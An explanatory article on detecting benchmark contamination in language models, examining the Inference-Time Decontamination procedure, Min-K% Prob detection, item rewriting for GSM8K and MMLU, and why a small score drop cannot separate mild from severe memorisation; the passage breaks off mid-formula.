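# Contamination detectors in benchmark evaluation: telling mild from severe memorisation when test items are rewritten

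## Leaked test questions and what "mild" and "severe" mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. Each question and its reference answer together form an item. Evaluators give the questions to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and report the share it answers correctly. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers and buyers use them to compare models.

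A benchmark score is useful mainly as a guide to how a model will do on questions it has not met before. Contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in the model's training data, can make the score too high because the model may be repeating answers. One response is to rewrite the questions and see whether the score falls. In *Inference-Time Decontamination*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argued that mild and severe contamination can both produce a small fall, so evaluators need a contamination detector to tell them apart. The strength of this argument depends partly on what "mild" and "severe" mean, and researchers have used the words for several different things.

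Zhu and colleagues used two well-known benchmarks. One is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems by human writers, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, sixteen people share them equally, and the model has to work out how many each person gets (six). About 7,500 of the problems are for training and 1,319 are for testing. The writers avoided problems that differ only in superficial details, so that solving an unseen problem would be evidence of ability.

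The other benchmark, MMLU, has 14,042 multiple-choice test questions. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), they span 57 subjects, and university students collected them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for professional examinations. A model has to write out a solution on GSM8K but only has to pick one of four options on MMLU, and this difference affects how easily leaked items raise a score.

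### How items reach a model, and what an outsider cannot see

Benchmark items can enter a language model's training data at two stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This text can contain anything public, including benchmarks, their answer keys and web pages that discuss them. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, which may include benchmark items by accident or by design. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) adds contamination after deployment, and notes that the field has no unified definition of contamination.

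Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination routes by what the leaked information is about: the item itself, the item's source document, the later outcome of an event the item asks about, or the general pattern of such items. A model with web or file access can also find the answers during the test. To separate a leaked item from a leaked source document, Angulo et al. ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. MMLU is an awkward case because some of its questions were on the web before anyone copied them into a benchmark, so keeping MMLU private would not have kept them out of training data.

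An outside evaluator usually cannot check any of this, because most developers do not publish their training data. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that this makes it impossible to search for overlapping text for most released models. Angulo and colleagues conclude that for closed models the truthful entry under contamination is often "unknown".

The evaluator also lacks the clean score, meaning the score that the model would have had without contamination. Measuring it would require a second copy of the model, trained in the same way but without the items, and normally nobody has trained one. The difference between the observed score and the clean score is the inflation:

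observed score = clean score + inflation

The evaluator knows only the left-hand side. Angulo and colleagues compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by having the answer key beforehand.

SWE-bench Verified is a recent case of a benchmark that lost its value partly in this way. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its 500 programming tasks come from real issue reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and announced in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, that it had stopped reporting scores on it.

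OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. For some tasks, all three reproduced either the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem statement. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The two problems compound each other because some faulty tests accept only one particular solution, which a model is much more likely to produce if it has seen it before. In one task, the tests depended on a parameter that the description never explicitly required, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included it, drawn from the software's release notes.

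This is good evidence of exposure, but OpenAI had no clean score for any of the three models, so the size of the inflation is unknown. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

### What a model may do with a leaked item

A model can store a test item without using it, so exposure alone does not show that a score is inflated. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) tested memorisation and exploitation separately. They pretrained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words, on Wikipedia text mixed with copies of labelled classification items, and left out a comparable set of items. They measured memorisation as how much more often the pretrained model fills in the correct label for items it has seen than for items it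 has not. They measured exploitation as the difference in task accuracy between seen and unseen items after fine-tuning.

Both measures rose with the number of copies. At 200 copies of a sentiment benchmark, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and a much larger amount of Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation was below 1. When the items came in the first third of pretraining, exploitation reached 17 points and exceeded memorisation, so the models were using labels that the memorisation test did not fully detect. These models were small by current standards, and Magar and Schwartz warn that some results may not generalise. Still, the experiment gives a reason for caution about detectors that look for traces of a stored item, because they measure memorisation rather than inflation, and either can exceed the other.

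A third possibility, noted by Zhu and colleagues, is that a model learns a skill from a leaked item, such as working through a problem step by step, and so still answers correctly after the item is rewritten. This gain counts as inflation by the definition above, since the model would not have had it without the leaked items. But unlike a copied answer, the skill also helps on new questions.

### How close the training text is to the test

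Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, define three levels of contamination by the relation between the leaked data, *D*<sub>con</sub>, and the test set, *D*<sub>test</sub>:

- Exact contamination: *D*<sub>con</sub> ⊆ *D*<sub>test</sub>. The training data contains verbatim copies of test items, such as the problem about Beth's cookies, word for word.
- Semantic-level contamination: for each test item *x* there is a training item *x′* with the same meaning, such as a paraphrase of the cookie problem.
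- Domain-level contamination: *D*<sub>con</sub> comes from approximately the same distribution as the test set. The training data might hold other problems by the same writers, for instance, but not the cookie problem itself.

The boundaries are less firm than the notation suggests. A problem that keeps Beth's numbers but tells a new story about candies does not have the same meaning as the original, yet it is much closer to it than a random grade-school problem. This matters because Zhu and colleagues rewrite GSM8K items in this way.

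"Domain-level contamination" is also an odd use of the word "contamination". Chai and colleagues give two random splits of one benchmark as an example. By that standard, a developer who fine-tunes on GSM8K's official training problems has contaminated the GSM8K test, although Cobbe and colleagues released those problems for training. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score by some means other than the capability the benchmark claims to measure. It seems clearer to keep "contamination" for test items and their close variants, and to use "in-domain fine-tuning" when a developer trains a model further on material of the same kind as the benchmark, with or without the test items.

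### Four meanings of "degree"

Calling one model more contaminated than another can mean at least four things: more of the benchmark's items leaked, each leaked item appeared more often in training, the training text was closer to the items, or the score was more inflated.

The share of test items that leaked and the average accuracy gain on those items can give different pictures of how severe contamination is. If the other items are unaffected, the inflation of the whole score is the leaked share multiplied by the gain. Suppose a tenth of GSM8K (132 items) leaks to one model and its accuracy on those items rises by 40 points. Its score is then 4 points too high. If all 1,319 items leak to a second model and its accuracy rises by 4 points, its score is also 4 points too high. The first model looks more severely contaminated when judged by the gain per item, and the second when judged by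 the share of items leaked.

How closely leaked data matches the test questions is also a poor guide to how much it inflates scores. Chai and colleagues found that domain-level contamination, with the leaked data repeated three times, raised one Mistral model's score by 7 points on MMLU and by 59 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

The effect of repeating a test question in training depends on the model's size and how much other text it is trained on. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on web text with questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, inserted between 4 and 144 times each. They held back another 10,000 questions to get a clean score, which outside evaluators lack. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter,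 a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal.

| Parameters | Unseen items | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four repetitions inflate accuracy on the leaked items by about 6 points in the smallest model and by more than 15 in the two largest. At 144 repetitions every model is near the ceiling, and the inflation is smaller for larger models because their clean scores are higher.

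More training text weakens the effect. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 repetitions added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but had no measurable effect at fifteen times the Chinchilla ratio. Bordt and colleagues traced this to forgetting. When they inserted the questions early and then continued training on five times the Chinchilla quantity of fresh text, even items the model had seen 144 times no longer gave it an advantage. Forgetting stalled when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new ones.

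They also tried a larger model, OLMo-7B, starting from a partly trained version. Four repetitions raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared within the first 13% of the remaining training. Many current models are trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla quantity of text, so a few stray copies early in pretraining may do little harm. A leak during fine-tuning is probably more serious, since much less text follows it.

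In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which models must write out their solutions. They pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set. Scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models up to about 10 copies, then jumped to the ceiling at around 100.

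Ten repetitions would have been more than enough to inflate the scores in the table above. The format is probably part of the reason. To score on a multiple-choice question, a model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, whereas to use a memorised solution it has to reproduce tens or hundreds of tokens without an error. If the format does matter in this way, the same number of repetitions could be severe contamination for MMLU and mild for GSM8K.

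Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is low when a model predicts a text well, and the leak lowered it well before it affected scores. In almost all of the contaminated models, including those with a single copy of the test set in their training data, loss on the test set was lower than the floor they had estimated for uncontaminated training with unlimited computing power. That floor is extrapolated from small models and should not be taken too literally, but lower loss with unchanged scores again reflects the difference between storing items and using them.

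When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models' performance fell to the level of uncontaminated models at every dose of contamination they tested. The contaminated models had memorised solutions and learned little mathematics from them. They were too small to solve such problems without contamination (the uncontaminated ones scored close to zero), so the result may not carry over to models that can.

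Schaeffer and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This lowered loss on the test items for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of them, and raised it for models that had seen more. On altered problems that no model had seen, loss fell in 14 of 17 conditions. The heavily contaminated models apparently learned something general but forgot their stored solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the test items.

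The same model can show large or negligible score inflation depending on test settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test questions, and cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models.

### Two recipes and an undefined pair of words

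In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) create two levels of contamination by fine-tuning. For mild contamination, they mix the benchmark data with 20,000 samples of general instruction-following data and train the model on the mixture for one epoch (one pass through the data). For severe contamination, which they call "intensive", they train on the benchmark data alone for three epochs. The mild condition represents a careless leak in pretraining, and the intensive one represents deliberate cheating by a developer.

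The two recipes differ in how often the test items are repeated and how much other text dilutes them, but not in how closely the text matches the test. The mild recipe is stronger than its name suggests. All of GSM8K's test items would make up about 6% of the samples, and all of MMLU's about 41%. By comparison, Bordt and colleagues calculate that 10,000 questions inserted once into the pretraining data of their 774-million-parameter model take up about 0.003% of the text. The mild recipe also adds the test items at the very end of training, so there is no later text that could cause the model to forget them. Results for "mild" contamination under this recipe therefore probably overstate the effect of an accidental leak in pretraining.

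Chai and colleagues grade severity only by how often each leaked item is repeated. They mix leaked items into general instruction data 1, 3 or 5 times each, and train a clean counterpart on the same number of samples without any benchmark items. Their middle level, three repetitions, matches the number in Sun and colleagues' intensive recipe, but the leaked items are diluted with the general instruction data.

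Zhu and colleagues do not define "mild" or "severe". They write that without detection "it would be impossible to distinguish between mild and severe contamination", since scores would change little in both cases. The sentence before this concerns models with so much in-domain training that even rewritten questions are familiar to them, which suggests that "severe" refers to the amount and breadth of similar material in training. "Mild" seems to mean that the model memorised few answers, so its score is only slightly inflated. These are separate properties, so a model with extensive in-domain training and very few memorised test answers would be severe in one sense and mild in the other. Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiment does not clarify the terms, because they fine-tuned a model on half of the test items and did not vary the degree of contamination.

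## Detect, rewrite, detect again: the procedure behind the argument

Inference-Time Decontamination (ITD) is a procedure for getting a usable score from a benchmark that may have leaked, without access to the model's training data. The evaluator looks for items the model has probably seen, rewrites them, and checks whether the new versions still resemble seen text. Zhu and colleagues call these stages detection, rewrite and assurance. The earlier *CLEAN–EVAL* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) also paraphrases benchmark items, but without a contamination detector.

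For one model and one benchmark, ITD works as follows:

1. Compute a detector score for each item from the probabilities that the model assigns to the item's tokens.
2. Compare the score with a threshold for that model and benchmark. Items at or below the threshold stay as they are.
3. Have GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, rewrite each item above the threshold.
4. Run the detector on the new version. If its score is still above the threshold, rewrite it again, starting from the latest version, up to a limit of three rewrites.
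5. Test the model on the resulting mixture of original and rewritten items.

The detector flags different items for different models, so two models can get different versions of the same test. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they store and reuse the rewrites so that when an item is flagged for two models, both at least get the same new wording.

Zhu and colleagues posted their preprint in June 2024 and published the paper that November in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The author order changed slightly, but both abstracts report the same results. The preprint is inconsistent on some details, including how long the authors trained their test model and how many items the detector flagged.

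### The detector score

Ideally, the detector would flag only the items that a model answers purely from memory. Zhu and colleagues had no such detector, so they used one that looks for text from the model's training data, reasoning that a model can only memorise text it was trained on. The detector can therefore also flag items that do not inflate the score.

The detector is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It needs the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, so an evaluator can use it only on models that reveal these probabilities. Most tokens in ordinary prose are fairly easy to predict whether or not the model has seen the text. Shi and colleagues' hypothesis is that an unseen text usually also contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and that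 a seen text contains fewer of them. Their score therefore ignores the easy tokens:

Min-K% Prob(*x*) = (1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)

The sum runs over the *k*% of tokens in the text *x* that have the lowest probabilities, and *E* is the number of those tokens. The logarithm is zero for a token with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. A score close to zero suggests that the model has seen the text.

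If we treat each of the ten words in the invented sentence "Ana packs nine jars of plum jam for her neighbours" as one token, then with *k* = 20 only the two least likely words count. If a model that has not seen the sentence gives "plum" a probability of 0.01, "Ana" 0.04 and every other word more than 0.04, the score, using natural logarithms, is (−4.61 − 3.22)/2 = −3.91. If training on the sentence raises the probabilities of "plum" and "Ana" to 0.20 and 0.30, and they are still the least likely words, the score rises to (−1.61 − 1.20)/2 = −1.41. A threshold such as −2.5 would separate the two cases.

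Zhu and colleagues print a different formula, which averages the probabilities instead of their logarithms. In the example, this gives 0.025 before training and 0.25 after, so both formulas show a clear rise. They can disagree when one word is far less likely than the rest, because that word lowers an average of logarithms much more than an average of probabilities. If another model gave "plum" 0.002, "Ana" 0.50 and everything else more than 0.50, the average probability would be 0.251, almost the same as for the model that had trained on the sentence. The average logarithm would be −3.45, close to the value for the model that had not. Shi and colleagues were looking for very unlikely words, so the change probably makes the detector weaker.

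The difference does not seem to be a misprint, because Zhu and colleagues flag items that score above thresholds between 0.23 and 0.56, and an average of log-probabilities can never be greater than zero. Shi and colleagues are not fully consistent either. The algorithm in their appendix adds up negative logarithms, so a high value there means the text is unseen.

Min-K% Prob also tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words, as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. This bias matters for simple story problems. Several later detectors try to improve on Min-K% Prob. For instance, Min-K%++ normalises each token's score, and *Gap-K%* (2026) measures how far each token falls short of the model's top prediction.

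### Choosing K and the thresholds

The detector has two settings: the threshold and *k*, which determines how many tokens count. Shi and colleagues tried values of *k* from 10 to 50 on a validation set and found that 20 best distinguished seen from unseen texts.

Zhu and colleagues also chose 20, but they did so because it gave the largest difference between an item's detector scores before and after rewriting. This makes the detector sensitive to rewriting by design. Part of any fall in the score after a rewrite may be due to this choice, so the fall is weaker evidence that the model no longer recognises the item.

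It is also unclear whether Zhu and colleagues' 20 is a percentage of the tokens or a fixed number. Shi and colleagues define it as a percentage, but Zhu and colleagues' formula selects "K tokens", which would make it a fixed number. For a 22-word GSM8K problem, 20% is four or five words, while 20 tokens is nearly the whole question. A percentage seems more likely, because Zhu and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues for the method.

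To set a threshold, an evaluator needs some texts the model has seen and some it has not. For a test on copyrighted books, Shi and colleagues took excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and from 50 books first published in 2023, and chose the threshold that classified the most excerpts correctly. Matching seen and unseen exam questions are harder to find for a model whose training data is secret.

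Zhu and colleagues took a sample of test items, had them rewritten several times so that the new versions would be unfamiliar to the model, and divided the new versions into two equal groups. They trained the model on one group and chose the detection threshold that best separated the two groups. They repeated this for three small models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2-7B (Meta), Mistral-7B (Mistral) and Phi-3-mini (Microsoft).

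| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| MMLU | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

A GSM8K item with a score of 0.40 counts as leaked for Mistral-7B but not for the other two models, so a single threshold would not work for every model.

An advantage of this calibration is that the seen and unseen groups have the same origin and style. In a comparison of old and new books, a detector might respond to the period of the writing instead of the model's exposure to it. But the calibration also has two features that could make the thresholds unsuitable for real evaluations:

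- The model sees the texts at the very end of its training. A copy from early in pretraining, which the model has had time to forget, could fall below a threshold calibrated on fresh exposure.
- Half of the calibration items are seen. The threshold that gives the most correct classifications depends on this share, and will generally be too low for a benchmark of which only a few per cent has leaked.

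These two problems push in opposite directions, so it is hard to predict the overall bias.

To measure accuracy, Zhu and colleagues put solved examples in front of each question, eight for GSM8K and five for MMLU, as is standard, but they run the detector on the question alone. The standard examples are public and have probably entered many training sets, even where the test questions have not. Including them in the detector's input could raise the score of every item and cause the detector to flag many questions that were not in the model's training data.

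### Two ways of rewriting

For GSM8K, Zhu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to change the people, objects and setting but keep every number, calculation step and answer. In one original problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the solver must find the total number of bolts. In the rewritten version, a pizza recipe uses 2 cups of flour and half that amount of water, and the solver must find the total number of cups. Both answers are 3. A model that can do the arithmetic should find the two problems equally hard, but one that has only stored the robe text should get little help from it on the pizza problem.

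This approach does not suit MMLU, because changing the content of a factual question can change the correct answer, and someone would then have to check the new facts. For MMLU, GPT-4 only replaced words and phrases in the question and options with synonyms, leaving the central proper nouns and all numbers unchanged. For example, a question beginning "Boiling and freezing occur when water is subjected to" became "Water boils and freezes under what conditions?", and the option "decreased temperatures" became "Lowering of temperatures". GPT-4 was also instructed to avoid uncommon words, which could make a question harder to understand.

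A rewritten MMLU question is thus much closer to its original than a rewritten GSM8K problem is. It tests the same fact and has the same answer in the same position. A model that has learned to associate the fact with the option can still use this association, so rewriting is probably less effective against memorisation for MMLU.

GPT-4 sometimes got poor examples to imitate. The GSM8K instructions contain two pairs of original and rewritten problems. In one pair, the original problem is to calculate how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour ($10). The supposed rewrite is about a beekeeper who sells honey, and its numbers, steps and answer ($18) are all different.

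The MMLU instructions use a question about when the Renaissance took place. The rewritten version changes the option "The Late Middle Ages" to the era just before the Renaissance, and "The Classical Antiquity" to the period of transition from the Middle Ages. This moves the best answer from one option to another, which the rules forbid.

Some rewritten items have similar faults. In one GSM8K problem, Wendi gives each of her 20 chickens three cups of feed a day. The flock gets 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, which leaves 20 for the last meal. GPT-4 rewrote this as a problem about Carla, who makes three litres of food a day for her butterflies. The rewrite omits the word "each", so the butterflies eat 15 litres in the morning although Carla makes only three a day. The reference answer is still 20.

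Since each rewrite starts from the previous one, the second and third versions have the same fault. In the second, Julia bakes three chew sticks a day for 20 parrots, and the parrots eat 15 of them in the morning. A careful reader could guess what the problem means, but a model that remembers Wendi's chickens can reach the answer, 20, more easily. Such faults can lower the score of a model that has memorised nothing.

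### The controlled experiment

To test whether ITD lowers inflated scores, Zhu and colleagues needed to know which test items a model had seen. They split each benchmark's test items into two halves on which Llama-2-7B was equally accurate, at 12.6% for GSM8K and 45.9% for MMLU. They then trained the model on one half, with the answers, and held out the other. To limit the cost of rewriting, they applied ITD to a sample of only 850 leaked MMLU items, 50 from each of 17 subject categories.

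The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for the model before training use the original wording of the items that ITD later rewrote.

| | GSM8K | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 | 45.7 |
| After training, seen items | 40.1 | 87.5 |
| After training, seen items with ITD | 30.9 | 70.9 |
| After training, unseen items | 18.6 | 53.6 |

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues summarise these results as reductions of 22.9% for GSM8K and 19.0% for MMLU. These are relative reductions. Rewriting lowered the GSM8K score by 9.2 percentage points from 40.1%, and the MMLU score by 16.6 points from 87.5%. The effect on GSM8K is therefore larger than the effect on MMLU in relative terms, but only a little over half as large in percentage points.

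ITD removed less than half of the inflation on both benchmarks. The exact share depends on which score is treated as clean, and the experiment provides two candidates. The first is the model's score before training. By this measure, the inflation was 27.5 points on GSM8K and 41.8 on MMLU, and ITD removed 33% and 40% of it. The second is the trained model's score on the unseen items, which includes the benefit of anything useful the model learned from the leaked half, such as how to lay out a solution. By this measure, the inflation was 21.5 and 33.9 points, and ITD removed 43% and 49% of it.

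The items the detector missed explain only part of the remaining gap. It flagged 62.7% of the seen GSM8K items, but when Zhu and colleagues rewrote all the seen items, the score fell only to 28.8%, still about 10 points above the score on unseen items. The trained model seems to have kept some advantage on problems whose numbers and steps it had seen, even when the story around them was new.

In the detector's favour, it may have missed mainly items that the model had seen but was not answering from memory. Accuracy on the flagged GSM8K items was 51.3% before rewriting. Given the overall score of 40.1%, this implies an accuracy of about 21% on the seen items that the detector did not flag, close to the 18.6% on unseen items. But the gap between flagged and unflagged items could also arise without a leak, if predictable wording often goes with easy arithmetic.

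By the same arithmetic, accuracy on the flagged items was still about 37% after rewriting. The final score was 30.9%, but the same model solved only 18.6% of the unseen problems, so Zhu and colleagues' description of that score as a return to normal performance seems too strong.

Most of the fall in accuracy came with the first rewrite. Later rewrites brought smaller falls, and the curve then levelled off.

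The preprint first gives the length of training as one epoch, then a few lines later as three epochs for Llama 2 and two for "other models". The other models needed training only to calibrate their thresholds, so the longer runs may belong to that step. The discrepancy matters because the number of epochs is one of the differences between Sun and colleagues' mild and intensive recipes. The preprint also reports two rates at which the detector flagged seen MMLU items, 79.4% in the results table and 82.1% in the text.

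A later test of ITD on other models gave much weaker results. Chai and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on data in which each leaked MMLU item appeared three times, and applied ITD as one of several methods for comparison. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the leaked items fell only from 89.2% to 88.6%, while its clean counterpart scored 45.1%. Llama 3 had the largest drop, from 92.1% to 88.6%, compared with 57.6% for its clean counterpart. Without any decontamination, Mistral-7B scored 87.5% on paraphrases of the leaked items, so rewording alone removed almost none of its advantage.

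Chai and colleagues used different models, a different training mixture and different paraphrases, and it is not clear which of these explains why their result differs from the 16.6-point drop in Llama-2-7B. But the comparison casts doubt on whether rewriting MMLU questions reliably removes much of the inflation. ITD lowered clean scores only slightly in their tests, by at most 1.6 points.

### Whether the rewritten items are as hard as the originals

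A falling score is evidence of memorisation only if the new items are no harder than the old ones. Zhu and colleagues checked this by testing Llama-2-7B on the same rewritten items before they trained it. Its accuracy went from 12.6% to 13.3% on GSM8K and from 45.7% to 44.0% on the MMLU sample. These changes amount to about five more correct answers out of 660 and about 14 fewer out of 850, and both could easily be due to chance. The trained model's drops of 9.2 and 16.6 points are far larger, so a general increase in difficulty does not explain them.

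This is the best evidence in the paper that ITD acts on memorisation, but it has a limitation on GSM8K. Llama-2-7B failed almost seven out of eight of the original GSM8K problems. If a rewrite makes one of those problems impossible to solve, as may have happened with the butterflies, the score stays the same because the model had already failed it. A stronger model that solves 80% or 90% of the originals would lose points on many of the same faulty items. Rewriting could therefore still lower stronger models' scores for reasons unrelated to contamination.

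Sun and colleagues raise another objection to comparing total scores. A model can have the same accuracy on two versions of a benchmark but get different questions right, in which case the new version may be testing something else. They propose measuring *fidelity*, the share of items on which an uncontaminated model's result, right or wrong, is the same before and after rewriting. They also measure *resistance*, the share of rewritten items on which the result is the same whether or not the model has trained on the originals.

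Sun and colleagues applied both measures to 20 ways of updating a benchmark, including ITD's rewriting, using 10 models and five benchmarks. None of the 20 had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged benchmark on all five, and none did well on both measures. They also point out that earlier work, including Zhu and colleagues', did not establish that the model was uncontaminated before the experiment. Zhu and colleagues themselves suspected that Llama 2 was already contaminated with MMLU.

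Zhu and colleagues also compared the rewritten items with the originals by hand, looking for simpler descriptions and added information. The new wording was more common or straightforward in at most 11.76% of the MMLU sample and 8.03% of the GSM8K items, but they judged that the difficulty had not changed. The rewriting changed the answer in 3.9% of the GSM8K items. They report that the reference answers for these items were still correct, presumably because GPT-4 wrote a new solution along with each new problem.

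These checks are mainly suited to finding items that have become easier. But the method uses a falling score as evidence, so items that become harder or stop making sense are the more important risk. The missing "each" in the butterfly problem is neither a simplification in the intended sense nor added information, so a reviewer who looked only for those could pass it.

### Why Zhu and colleagues want a detector

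An evaluator could skip the detector and rewrite every item. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons against this, the more practical of which is cost. Each rewrite is a paid call to GPT-4, and an item can be rewritten up to three times. A detector should save the most when only a small part of the benchmark has leaked. But even in their experiment, where every item in the seen half had leaked, they estimate that rewriting everything increased the overhead by about 300%.

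Their other reason is that some developers train a model on so much benchmark-like material that even the rewritten questions resemble its training data. Its score then hardly falls, just like the score of a model that memorised little. Running the detector again on the rewritten items is supposed to distinguish the two, because the detector should keep flagging those items if the model has trained on very similar material.

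Zhu and colleagues add in their limitations section that a developer could use their procedure to produce many rewritten test items and train a model on them. They concede that their rewriting would then have little effect, but maintain that the detection stage could still distinguish such a model from an uncontaminated one. The Llama 2 experiment does not test this claim, because the trained model's score fell clearly after rewriting, and that fall alone was enough to show that it had memorised answers.

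## Why a small drop has two explanations

Zhu and colleagues' claim that mild and severe contamination are "impossible to distinguish" without a detector concerns the rewriting drop, which is the score on the original items minus the score on their rewritten versions. The argument has four steps:

1. Without a detector, the evaluator has only the original score and the rewritten score.
2. If contamination is mild, the drop is small because the model memorised few answers.
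3. If contamination is severe, the drop can also be small because the rewritten items are familiar to the model too.
4. A small drop therefore does not show whether contamination is mild or severe.

When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite every GSM8K test problem, without using the detector to choose among them, Mistral-7B's score fell from 41.7% to 39.7%. Mistral may have memorised almost nothing, or it may have been trained on so many similar problems that giving the test problems new stories made little difference.

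A small drop can mean that the model has not memorised the test items, or that it remembers the answers well enough to cope with any paraphrase. Researchers often treat it as reassuring. *SPENCE* (2026), for example, describes a contamination test for benchmarks in which a model translates questions into database queries. The test checks whether accuracy falls as paraphrases move further from the original wording, and constant accuracy counts as "no contamination / robust generalization", even though both kinds of model would get that result.

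### The argument as arithmetic

A simple model makes the problem easier to see. It is an illustration and does not come from Zhu and colleagues. Let *a* be the clean score, *m* the share of items whose answers the model memorised, and *r* the carry-over rate, which is the share of memorised items that the model still answers from memory after rewriting. Suppose that memorised items are as hard on average as the rest, that answers from memory are always correct, and that rewriting does not change the difficulty. Memorisation then helps only on the items that the model would otherwise get wrong, a share of 1 − *a*:

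original score = *a* + *m*(1 − *a*)

rewritten score = *a* + *mr*(1 − *a*)

rewriting drop = *m*(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

The inflation is *m*(1 − *a*), so the drop equals the inflation multiplied by 1 − *r*. The evaluator knows two scores and has three unknowns, and very different models can produce the same pair of scores:

| | Slightly inflated model | Heavily inflated model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score (*a*) | 82% | 40% |
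| Memorised share (*m*) | 33.3% | 80% |
| Carry-over rate (*r*) | 0% | 87.5% |
| Original score | 88% | 88% |
| Rewritten score | 82% | 82% |
| Rewriting drop | 6 points | 6 points |
| Inflation | 6 points | 48 points |

The slightly inflated model memorised a third of the items but could already solve most of those, so memory adds only 6 points to its score, and rewriting removes all 6. In the heavily inflated model, memory adds 48 points, and rewriting also removes 6, leaving 42 points of inflation.

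Any clean score between 0 and 82% fits the same two results. If the clean score were 70%, the model would have memorised 60% of the items and carried over two thirds of those to the rewritten versions. The drop therefore gives only the minimum inflation, here 6 points. If the test has four options per question and the clean model does at least as well as guessing, the maximum is 63 points.

Looking at individual answers does not help tell the two explanations apart, because a model gets both versions of an item right whether it can solve the item or remembers it in both wordings. If both models in the table answer consistently, each gets 82% of the items right in both versions, 6% right only in the original version, and 12% wrong in both.

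Real models are less consistent than this. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail an original question and then answer a paraphrase of it correctly. A 6-point drop could therefore occur when a model gets 10% of items wrong only after rewriting and 4% right only after rewriting. Some of the new errors could come from sensitivity to wording rather than memorisation.

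Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, show that averages can mislead even when the clean score is known. They study methods that try to suppress memorised answers while a model is generating text. If such a method leaves the chance of a correct answer too high on half of the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half, the average matches the clean score even though the chance is wrong for every question. They propose sampling many answers to each question and comparing the success rates, question by question, with those of a clean model, which an outside evaluator does not have.

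### What a third measurement would add

A perfect detector of memorised answers would supply *m*. The evaluator could then calculate the clean score from the original score alone:

*a* = (original score − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

For the heavily inflated model, this gives (0.88 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.40, the correct value, and the evaluator would not need the rewritten score. But a small error in *m* changes the result a lot. An estimate of 75% would give a clean score of 52%, and an estimate of 85% would give 20%. A second problem is that existing detectors estimate the share of items seen, not *m*.

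A detector brings unknowns of its own, as Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) explain in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*. They describe a detector's outputs on a partly leaked benchmark as a mixture:

*Q*<sub>α</sub> = (1 − α)*P*<sub>0</sub> + α*P*<sub>1</sub>

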